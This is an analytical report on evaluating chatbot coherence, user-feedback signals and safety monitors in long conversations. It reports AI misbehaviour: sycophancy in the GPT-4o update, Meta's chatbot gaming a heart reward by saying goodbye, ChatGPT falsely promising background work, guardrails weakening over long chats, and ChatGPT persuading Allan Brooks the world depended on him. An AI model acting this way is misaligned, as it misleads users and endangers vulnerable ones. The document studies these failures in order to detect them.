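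The phone calls come from BETOLD, a collection of 13,524 real calls to automated customer service, and are the study's only evidence from live users. To protect callers, the data contains summaries of what each side wanted instead of their words. A call counts as a failure if the caller hung up late in the conversation or the system passed the call to a person, which shows how the call ended but not whether any reply was incoherent. About a third of the calls failed, so a program that predicted success every time would be right about 67% of the time, almost exactly the trained detector's score. Unlike that program, the detector finds some failures, but it also flags some successful calls. The untrained small model scored higher than the detector on these calls, at 71.6%, when its prompt included four examples.

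#### Using a large model only when needed

Ghassel and colleagues propose a system in which a mid-sized model drafts each reply and the small detector checks it in less than half a second. If the detector reports a breakdown with enough confidence, a much larger model writes a new reply. The detector checks that reply too, and the cycle can repeat up to a set number of times.

They estimate that this costs 54% less than using the largest model throughout. The figure comes from a price calculation for a 15-turn conversation in which 10% of the replies need rewriting:

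- largest model for every reply: $0.0461;
- mid-sized model with the detector and occasional rewriting: $0.0213;
- mid-sized model for every reply, unchecked: $0.0138.

The proposed system would cost 54% more for an operator that already uses the mid-sized model, though better conversations may justify the extra cost.

The 10% figure is also optimistic. If 65% of the English test replies are breakdowns, the published scores imply that the detector catches about 88% of breakdowns and wrongly flags about 31% of good replies. If 10% of replies were breakdowns, it would flag about 37% of them all, and only about a quarter of those flags would be right. If the larger model rewrote every flagged reply, the saving over using that model for every reply would shrink to about 24%, after counting the cost of the discarded drafts. A stricter confidence threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more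 breakdowns.

### ChatChecker

ChatChecker uses GPT-4o as its detector without training it. Mayr and colleagues added 17 general error types from earlier research to the prompt. For assistants that carry out tasks, they added nine more, such as failing to update information or to recognise a request outside the assistant's job. The detector reports which of these errors a reply contains.

On the English data, GPT-4o caught 82% of breakdowns with the list, up from 73% with an earlier prompt from Ghassel's group. Its flags were right slightly less often, 72% of the time instead of 74%, but overall accuracy rose from 65.2% to 66.9%.

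Those English results are weaker than they look. A program that flagged every reply would be right 65% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of breakdowns caught with the share of flags that are right, would be 0.79, higher than ChatChecker's 0.76. ChatChecker's 84.2% accuracy on the Japanese data is more impressive, because fewer than half of those replies are breakdowns and flagging every reply would be right less than half the time.

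The two studies also report different accuracy for GPT-4o. Ghassel and colleagues report 81.4% on the English data without examples in the prompt, while Mayr and colleagues got 65.2% with the group's earlier prompt. Differences in the prompt or the scoring may explain part of this gap, which is another reason for operators to calibrate a detector on their own labels.

Identifying the type of error is harder still. On 2,200 Japanese breakdowns, ChatChecker's labels matched the annotators' exactly in 18.8% of cases and included at least one of the same error types in 53.4%. The exact-match rate is low partly because the annotators could assign only one label for some types, while ChatChecker could list every type that seemed to fit. Still, if these labels show a 20% rise in contradictions, an operator should have people read a sample before concluding that the rise is real.

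ChatChecker can also test an assistant before release by having GPT-4o play users who are either cooperative or deliberately difficult. Mayr and colleagues report that the difficult users triggered breakdowns more effectively, but they counted the breakdowns with their own detector. If the detector tends to mistake tense conversations for incoherent ones, it will exaggerate the difference.

### Scoring whole conversations

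A score for each turn shows where a conversation went wrong but not how much it mattered. If an airline's assistant gives 19 good replies and one wrong departure time, the passenger misses her flight even though 95% of the replies were good. A score for the whole conversation can reflect how serious that one error was.

Turn-level errors also add up over a conversation, as a guardrail's flags do over a session. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of good replies at random, about 54% of conversations with 15 good replies will contain at least one false flag. An operator therefore shouldn't count every flagged conversation as incoherent.

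Whole-conversation scores also have problems. Mayr and colleagues had GPT-4o rate conversations from 1 to 5 and measured the rank correlation between its ratings and people's. A correlation of 1 means both put the conversations in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 for 125 everyday chats, but only 0.22 to 0.27 in three samples of 100 task-oriented conversations, such as booking a hotel. Correlations that low make the ratings of little use for deciding which of two customer-service conversations went better.

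These correlations aren't directly comparable to the accuracy of turn-level detectors. For a customer-service assistant, though, it makes sense to use turn-level flags to choose conversations, then have people judge whether the customer in each one got what she needed.

#### Similarity scores

Measuring embedding similarity takes less computation. Each message is converted to a list of numbers, as Clio does to group its summaries, and the lists are compared. Two messages about the same subject usually score high.

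But similarity measures whether a turn stays on the subject, which is different from coherence. In the dinner conversation, the answer about the cat would probably score low against the earlier turns even though it was a good reply. The two statements about when to cook the risotto contradict each other, but they would score high because they concern the same dish. Similarity is much better at catching repetition, since the two histories of risotto in turns 6 and 7 would score as nearly identical.

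Older measures, such as BLEU, count the words a reply shares with a reference answer. Mayr and colleagues note that earlier research found these measures inadequate for dialogue.

### What happens when a request arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence that models handle long conversations badly. The researchers measured whether a model could still complete a task when the user revealed the details gradually. They didn't label replies as coherent or incoherent.

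"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One is a school maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready and then adds one fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. The model therefore has to revise its answer once the user mentions the melting.

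Each model attempted every task in three forms:

1. the original instruction in one message;
2. all the pieces as a list in one message;
3. one piece per message, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

The six types of task were writing Python functions, database queries, software commands, solutions to maths problems, table captions and summaries. Laban and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times on each version, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

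Scores fell by a relative 39% on average when the pieces of an instruction arrived one at a time, so a model that scored 90 would drop to about 55. Every model got worse on every task. When a single message listed all the pieces, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the fall. The 2026 conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* explains that the scoring even favoured the conversations, because a model could answer after every message and only its best attempt counted.

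#### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divided the fall into two parts by comparing the ten runs of each task. They call a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) its aptitude, and the gap between that and its score in the worse runs (the 10th percentile) its unreliability:

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same task, the gap between good and bad runs averaged about 50 points. The models could usually still do the work, but whether they succeeded in a given run depended much more on chance.

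Part of this result follows from the definitions. In four of the six types of task, an answer scores either 0 or 100. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, a task that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs gets 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A model could therefore drop from eight successes to two without changing either figure, though a user would see that drop as more than a loss of reliability.

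Lowering the temperature to 0, which makes output less random, reduced GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but in the split conversations it stayed at around 30. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Laban and colleagues found that the models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation, which a reviewer would label as forgetting. GPT-4o scored 59% on four tasks, compared with 93% when given the original instructions. Repeating the user's earlier messages at each turn raised the 59% to 65%. Repeating them all at the end raised it to 77%, but a live system has no way to identify the last message in advance.

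### Repeats on newer models

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onwards on the same six tasks. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average fall shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The article says the 33% is measured against the single-message list instead of the original instruction. If so, the comparable figure for the older models would be about 36%, and the improvement is smaller than it seems.

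*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the tasks with the pieces in a more logical order. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with systems that search a collection of documents before answering.

| Test | Models | Tasks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
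| Laban and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six types | 39% |
| Later test, from The Decoder | GPT-5 and newer | The same six | 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Four of the six | 47% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Four of the six | 36% |
| Handa and Azad | Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna | Answering questions from documents | 12% |

GPT-5.2 did surprisingly badly, falling from about 91% to 48.5%, below the 53.6% that the much older GPT-4o-mini scored in the same test. (Liu and colleagues give the starting figure as 92.7%, but their four task scores average 91%.) Their GPT-4o-mini result is close to the 50.4% that Laban and colleagues found on these tasks, so the new order of the pieces probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's low score.

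The smaller fall in document search has a different cause from the one in the original experiment. Handa and Azad found that much of the loss came from the search, which returned worse passages when the user's wording changed. With a simple keyword search, rewording alone cut scores by 11.7 points. The system recovered 5.2 of those points in conversation because it searched again after every message. But even when both versions had found all the necessary passages, answers in conversation scored 11.6 points lower. An operator of such a system should record which passages each search returned, or it won't know whether to repair the search or the model.

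Across these tests, unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Models also differed widely. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best scores overall but lost 5.4 points in conversation, while Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7. So a high score on single questions doesn't show that a model will perform well in conversation.

#### Can better models fix it?

Liu and colleagues argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because users leave out information that only they have and the model falls back on what an average user would want. They added a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, guided by lessons from earlier failures, and GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%. A memory tool that retrieved earlier facts helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 56.5%. This suggests that the model had the facts but didn't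 use them properly.

The theory is a poor fit for this test. The user has revealed every piece by the last message, and models do well when they receive the same pieces in a list. The rewriting model's success also shows that most of the information needed was already in the conversation. The theory is more convincing for real users who never mention what they want.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It trained five models to behave in conversation as they do with a complete request, and reports that this training can largely close the gap when the problem is missing detail. Its test sets had about 100 instructions per task, and the models it names are small. This and Gemma's result make a permanent limit look unlikely, but the tests of GPT-5 and later models show that commercial developers hadn't removed the problem.

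### From simulated conversations to live ones

The falls in the table don't measure how often live conversations become incoherent. The simulated users revealed one fact at a time, rarely objected to a wrong assumption and always gave all the facts by the end. Losses in real use could be larger or smaller. Laban and colleagues expect them to be larger, since people change their minds or never give all the details. But real users can also correct the assistant or start again, and many ask simple questions that fit in one message.

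*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) is somewhat closer to real use because its questions come from patients. An AI judge scored GPT-5's answers at 75.2 for the opening question and 59.0 two questions later. Claude Haiku's score fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their first ones, so the conversation may not account for the whole drop.

An operator that is allowed to store its users' conversations can check whether a failure came from the conversation or from the difficulty of the task. *TurnFlow* (2026), a test with 490 simulated scenarios, takes conversations that a model repeatedly fails and gives the model the same task in a single message. If the model then succeeds, the conversation was the problem, and if it still fails, the task is probably too hard for it. *TurnFlow* also rewrites conversations that went well, because putting a request into a single message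 can make it worse. With live conversations, someone has to write the single message without adding anything the user never said, and the operator should run both versions several times, since one success may be luck.

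## What users' reactions reveal and hide

Users' behaviour also provides evidence of faults. Some signals are explicit, such as a thumbs-down or an appeal against a block. Most are implicit, so the operator has to infer them from what the user did next. Each can also occur when nothing is wrong, as these examples from an airline's assistant show.

| Signal | A failure it can indicate | An innocent cause that looks the same |
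|---|---|---|
| Low rating | The assistant gave the wrong baggage limit | It gave the right limit, and the passenger dislikes it |
| Rephrasing | It misunderstood her question | She has thought of a different question |
| Correction | It quoted flights for the wrong day | She typed the wrong day herself |
| Repeated request | It ignored what she asked | Her connection dropped and she sent the message again |
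| Abandonment | The answer was wrong and she gave up | The answer was complete |
| Appeal | The guardrail blocked a legitimate request | The block was correct and she wants an exception |
| Worsening tone | The replies are frustrating her | The replies are fine, but her flight is cancelled |

Appeals also require the user to know that a guardrail acted, which nobody outside Anthropic could know about Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

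Operators can sometimes use another record to tell whether a user's reaction came from a failure or an innocent cause. If a passenger asks how to change her flight and then leaves the chat, the booking system will show whether she changed it. If she didn't, and she phones the airline the next morning, the answer probably failed. The operator of a general chatbot rarely has such a record, because users act on its answers elsewhere, for example by cooking a dinner or sending a letter.

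### Rephrasing, from voice assistants to chatbots

The early research on rephrasing comes from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which mostly handled short commands. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) gives the example of "play maj and dragons", a misheard request for the band Imagine Dragons. Alexa replies that it can't find the band. Some customers give up, while others say the name more clearly and get their music. Amazon used such pairs of failed and successful requests to repair similar errors automatically. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) combined rephrase detection with a program that marks turns where the user seems dissatisfied.

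*Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020) notes that a user's second request after an error isn't always a rephrasing of the first, since she may have changed her mind or given a new command. Amazon's researchers kept these pairs of requests in the training data so that the software would learn to leave such requests unchanged. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) reports that a later system, which ran in 11 locales and six languages, reduced the defects that customers experienced by up to 31%.

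These methods suit commands with one right result. A chatbot that misunderstands a question usually still gives a fluent answer, and a user who writes again may want to know more.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' reactions in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. Most LMSYS users had come to compare models. The researchers labelled each user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for missing information.

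Negative feedback was very common and praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. By contrast, *WildFeedback* (2024) reports signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only about 12.8% of WildChat's 148,715 multi-turn conversations.

Much of the gap probably comes from how each study defined feedback. *WildFeedback* looked for expressions such as "thank you" and "revise it", while Liu and colleagues also counted a request to label the axis of a chart. Some of their 34 WildChat conversations were also very long. An operator that reports a rate of negative feedback therefore has to say what it counted, and can compare that rate with another company's only if both used the same definition.

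Automatic detection of users' reactions adds its own errors. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with human annotators on satisfaction (kappa 0.69) but less well on dissatisfaction (0.50), which matters more for finding faults. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of its flags were right. Newer models would probably do better.

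Liu and colleagues then ran their detector on thousands of messages. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of wrongful refusals. Users' praise also tended to follow slightly more toxic requests. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, so praise can point to a guardrail's false negative. Both results are tentative because the differences were small and the detector was weak.

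### Users who leave without complaining

Many users never notice a fault, and those who do may not mention it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English WildChat conversations, and it found a failure in 62,557 of them. Users visibly reacted in 12% of these, gave no sign of a problem in 79%, and reacted to some failures but not others in the remaining 9%.

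The 79% figure partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so no later message could contain a complaint. Among conversations with several turns, 50% of failures were still invisible, which is a serious gap for an operator that relies on complaints.

The most common pattern was the "walkaway", where the user leaves without solving the problem or signalling a failure. It is also very hard to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts and agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49% of the time (kappa = 0.16).

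Potts and Sudhof got much better agreement between the two judges by splitting the task. Three models checked each conversation for 63 specific features, such as whether the user expressed frustration or the assistant contradicted itself. The judges then received only a summary of those findings, and kappa for walkaways rose to 0.81. But both judges read the same summary, which would make them agree more even if it was wrong, so we can't infer from their agreement how many labels are correct.

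Complaints also vary by subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. An operator that ranked subjects by complaints might have its engineers fix coding answers while worse faults in health or history answers went unreported.

To test whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but that was nearly guaranteed because no user read the new answers. The rates may also differ in live use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that failure rates measured on WildChat requests were typically within a factor of three of those in ChatGPT's live traffic.

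Conversation length is an ambiguous signal. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long session can mean the user is either absorbed or confused.

### Whose satisfaction is it?

Ratings depend heavily on who gives them, although they look more direct. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which 90 people planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study with a Chinese-language assistant. The users themselves rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5.

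AI judges with general instructions predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21. Wang and colleagues then gave a judge a summary of what had separated a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, in each user's ratings on other kinds of task, and the correlation rose to 0.36. A much simpler method, which reused the same user's earlier scores, reached 0.33, so much of what made a rating predictable was who gave it.

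A change in the mix of users can create a false trend in ratings. Suppose half of an assistant's users are strict and give an average of 3.5, and the other half are generous and give 4.5. The overall average is 4.0. If an advertising campaign raises the generous group to 70%, the average rises to 4.2, though no user is happier. Comparing each user's ratings with their own earlier ones avoids this error, at least for people who rate more than once.

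Sun and colleagues at Alibaba wanted a satisfaction score for every conversation, including the great majority that users don't rate. They had experts score 700 real sessions from 1 to 5, then trained a small program to predict the scores from a language model's internal activations, the same kind of data that Anthropic's probe uses. The program's agreement with the experts was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for a large model that writes out its judgement. A smaller version also reached 0.73 and cost about $4 per 100,000 sessions.

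The 0.80 is impressive, but it measures agreement with experts who all applied the same written criteria. Wang and colleagues compared general AI judges with users' own ratings, and the judges did far worse. The two studies used different data and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, an operator that calls such a score "user satisfaction" should check it against ratings from users.

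### How OpenAI searches for unknown faults

A detector for contradictions will find contradictions, but an operator can't write a detector for a fault that nobody has thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses worsening moods to look for such faults in ChatGPT:

1. The company takes past conversations from users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models.
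2. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's sentiment deteriorates.
3. The judges consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and quote evidence from the conversation.
4. AI models group the diagnoses and summarise common themes.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and complained that all the data was gone. A judge given only the code might have found nothing wrong. In another case, a user waited for hours because ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it couldn't do.

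The method also found a possible romance scam in what Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch". A user wanted help with a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in such scams. The method flagged the conversation because the user mentioned being in distress, and the judge identified the possible scam only on closer examination.

The main quantitative finding is that conversations with worsening sentiment are "roughly twice as likely to contain OpenAI Model Spec violations". The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Sheahan gives no underlying rates, so the finding's practical value is hard to judge. Suppose 5% of 100,000 conversations show worsening sentiment, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reviewers who read only those 5,000 conversations would find 100 violations and miss 950, about nine in ten of the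 total. They would find violations about twice as fast as in a random sample, but 98% of the conversations they read would contain none.

The ratio may be too high. If the judge could read the user's angry messages, those messages may have made it more likely to report violations.

To check the method, OpenAI compared the themes for three of its models. The judges found GPT-5's tone less colloquial than GPT-4o's, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions, which matched public comments and internal tests. This shows that the method can recover known differences, but the evidence that it can find unknown ones comes mainly from examples like the macro.

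### Why sentiment is not a target

Sheahan states that sentiment is "not treated as a goal or optimization target". A misleading signal does little damage when sentiment is used only to search for conversations to review. If a passenger is angry because her ticket isn't refundable, a judge reads the conversation and finds that the assistant was right. If the airline trained its assistant to keep passengers happy, the same conversation would penalize the correct answer. The assistant could improve its score by promising a refund or by dropping a guardrail that annoys people.

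Meta tested the effects of training its chatbot to earn heart reactions from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a program to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages did. They then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on this prediction, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version handled at least a million prompts.

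| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on expert annotators' preferences.

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye, sometimes to people who hadn't finished talking. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

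Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. But the program sometimes penalised valid refusals and was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. An operator that watched only hearts would have ranked the version with the lowest helpfulness score as the best of the three.

The user reaction a chatbot is optimised for affects which faults appear in its replies. In older chatbot research, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that favouring replies that kept people talking produced more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because users answered when provoked. Favouring replies that led to positive sentiment reduced both kinds of message.

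### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' approval, and had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

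The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't measure how much each change contributed.

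Before OpenAI launched the new model, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided to go ahead because users had reacted positively.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

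OpenAI had no measure of whether the model agreed with users when it shouldn't. Its researchers were studying related problems, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The user trial couldn't fill this gap, because it measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the model, so the trial partly tested whether that training had made users like it.

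User ratings can miss sycophancy. If a man asks whether quitting his job tomorrow to sell ice sculptures is a brilliant idea and the assistant says yes, he may give it a thumbs-up. That rating will still be positive even if he later regrets the decision. A test that doesn't depend on user ratings could present the same plan twice, once from someone who loves it and once from someone who doubts it, and check whether the assistant's verdict changes to match each person's opinion.

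A search for worsening moods might have caught conversations in which the model made an angry user angrier, but it would probably have missed the man with the ice sculptures because his mood improved.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming that strangers were persecuting him, and these received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. The study covers only people who chose to rate, and it can't show how they would have rated a more careful answer. But it fits the idea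 that people mark down harmful advice only once they recognise the harm.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a report on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' impressions. That seems right, although a company can't cancel a launch every time a tester has a vague concern. It could instead delay the launch for a few days while the testers work out what bothers them and someone writes a test for it. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to add sycophancy to its launch tests.

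After launch, reviewers also need to read conversations that users liked. An operator can use stratified sampling, grouping conversations by user reaction. For example, reviewers could read 200 conversations with a thumbs-up, 200 with a thumbs-down and 600 with no rating.

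## How guardrails hold up in long conversations

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay and apologises for being slow, saying she slept badly. Five messages later she asks for a pasta recipe and adds that she hasn't felt like eating. By her twenty-first message she has also mentioned that she no longer answers her friends, can't concentrate and sees no point in going to lectures. A safety classifier that scores messages one at a time might rate the risk in each of these five remarks at 0.3. A guardrail that acts only at 0.7 or above would then let every message through, though anyone who had read all five remarks would worry about her.

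Professionals who assess such risks consider the signs together. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives examples from British public services. Under one domestic abuse checklist, a case with 14 or more "yes" answers normally goes to a meeting of several agencies. In six reviews of domestic homicides, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. Morrin et al. (2026) apply the same idea to chatbots and argue that mental health risk develops over time as people use them.

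### Summaries, running scores and re-reading

One way to monitor a whole conversation is to have a model keep a short running summary. After the student's second remark, the summary might read "sleeping badly, not eating", and the next check would use it along with her newest message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a version called safety summaries, in which a specially trained model writes brief factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when there is a serious safety concern, and can carry them into a new conversation.

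A summary is useful only if the model includes the details that later checks need. If it leaves out a bad night's sleep at message 1, the check at message 21 can't use that detail. Errors also persist, because every later check reads the same summary. OpenAI's summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in over 4,000 evaluations. That could mean that most contain a small error, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is completely wrong.

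OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. The announcement doesn't include starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% safe responses, or from 20% to 30%.

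Another method adds up the scores of single messages. To stop old messages from counting forever, the operator can shrink the total a little at each step:

running score = 0.9 × previous running score + score of the new message.

Suppose an ordinary message scores 0.02, the student's remarks score 0.3 each, and the alarm goes off at 1. Without the shrinking, her total passes 1 at the third remark, but any ordinary conversation longer than 50 messages also passes 1. With the shrinking, ordinary conversations never get above 0.2, however long they last. But the student's remarks come five messages apart, so her score reaches only 0.81 at the last one and the alarm doesn't go off. If she had made the same remarks in five consecutive messages, the fourth would have set it off. The operator has to choose between missing disclosures that are spread out and flagging conversations just because they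 are long.

The most thorough method has a model re-read the entire conversation at intervals. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests this as a way to detect signs that a user is forming a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. Its monitor evaluates the full dialogue five times and combines the verdicts at three levels of sensitivity. The test used only 30 dialogues, all written by a language model, so it shows that the method can work but provides little evidence about error rates in deployment.

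When a model evaluates the same dialogue five times, the rule for combining its verdicts greatly affects how many dialogues are flagged. If each evaluation wrongly flags 10% of harmless dialogues and the errors are independent, 41% of harmless dialogues are flagged at least once, but under 1% are flagged by a majority. Requiring all five evaluations to agree removes nearly every false alarm, but if each catches 80% of harmful dialogues, all five agree on only 33% of them. In practice the errors won't be independent, since the same model reads the same text each time.

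The table gives rough costs for a conversation of 200 messages with 150 tokens each.

| Monitor | Tokens it reads | A typical cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 30,000 | One alarming phrase without its context |
| Running score | 30,000 | Many slightly worrying messages |
| Running summary of 200 tokens | 70,000, plus what it writes | A mistake in the summary |
| Re-reading after every 20th message | 165,000 | Ten chances to raise a flag |
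| Re-reading after every message | About 3 million | 200 chances to raise a flag |

Re-reading the whole conversation after every message takes about 100 times as much compute as checking each message on its own. Re-reading it after every 20th message takes far less, but can miss a crisis for up to 19 messages if it begins just after a check. Having the chat model do the re-reading itself, as in Anthropic's self-assessment, avoids most of the extra compute.

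### OpenAI's statement and its estimates

The guardrails trained into a model can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also reported a separate fault in which classifiers underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block it.

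In its statement, OpenAI doesn't say how often this happened or after how many messages. An operator could plot the failure rate against message number, but people who write 200 messages differ from people who write five, so the graph wouldn't separate the effect of length from differences between users. A cleaner test puts the same message at different points in the same conversation. In one such experiment from 2026, described by Peart and colleagues, Mark Kalinich and others inserted statements after 0 to 200 turns of real therapy transcripts. The models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they appeared, which supports OpenAI's account.

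Two months later, OpenAI published estimates of how many people such failures could affect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for live traffic:

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
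| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* mentions 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers greatly, and that it must accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be false positives. The company doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for such errors.

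These seem to be the latest estimates. OpenAI's May 2026 update reports better test scores but not how many users show signs of crisis, and Peart and colleagues still cite the October 2025 figures in November 2026. ChatGPT has passed a billion weekly users since those figures were published. Applying the old percentage to the new total gives 1.5 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning, but this estimate assumes that neither the users nor their behaviour has changed in a year.

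The same announcement reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by about 65% in conversations about mental health emergencies or suicide, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. On a new set of difficult long conversations, the latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". How reassuring this is depends on whether the figure counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contained no failure, that is a strong result for cases selected to be hard. But if the figure counts replies, a conversation with 50 sensitive replies would have a 92% chance of containing at least one bad one, assuming failures are independent.

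Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has called on AI companies to disclose more. In a passage that Santa Clara University quotes, he warns that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

### The transcripts of Allan Brooks

Adler has examined the transcripts of one very long conversation in detail, with the user's permission. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced the user, Allan Brooks, that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

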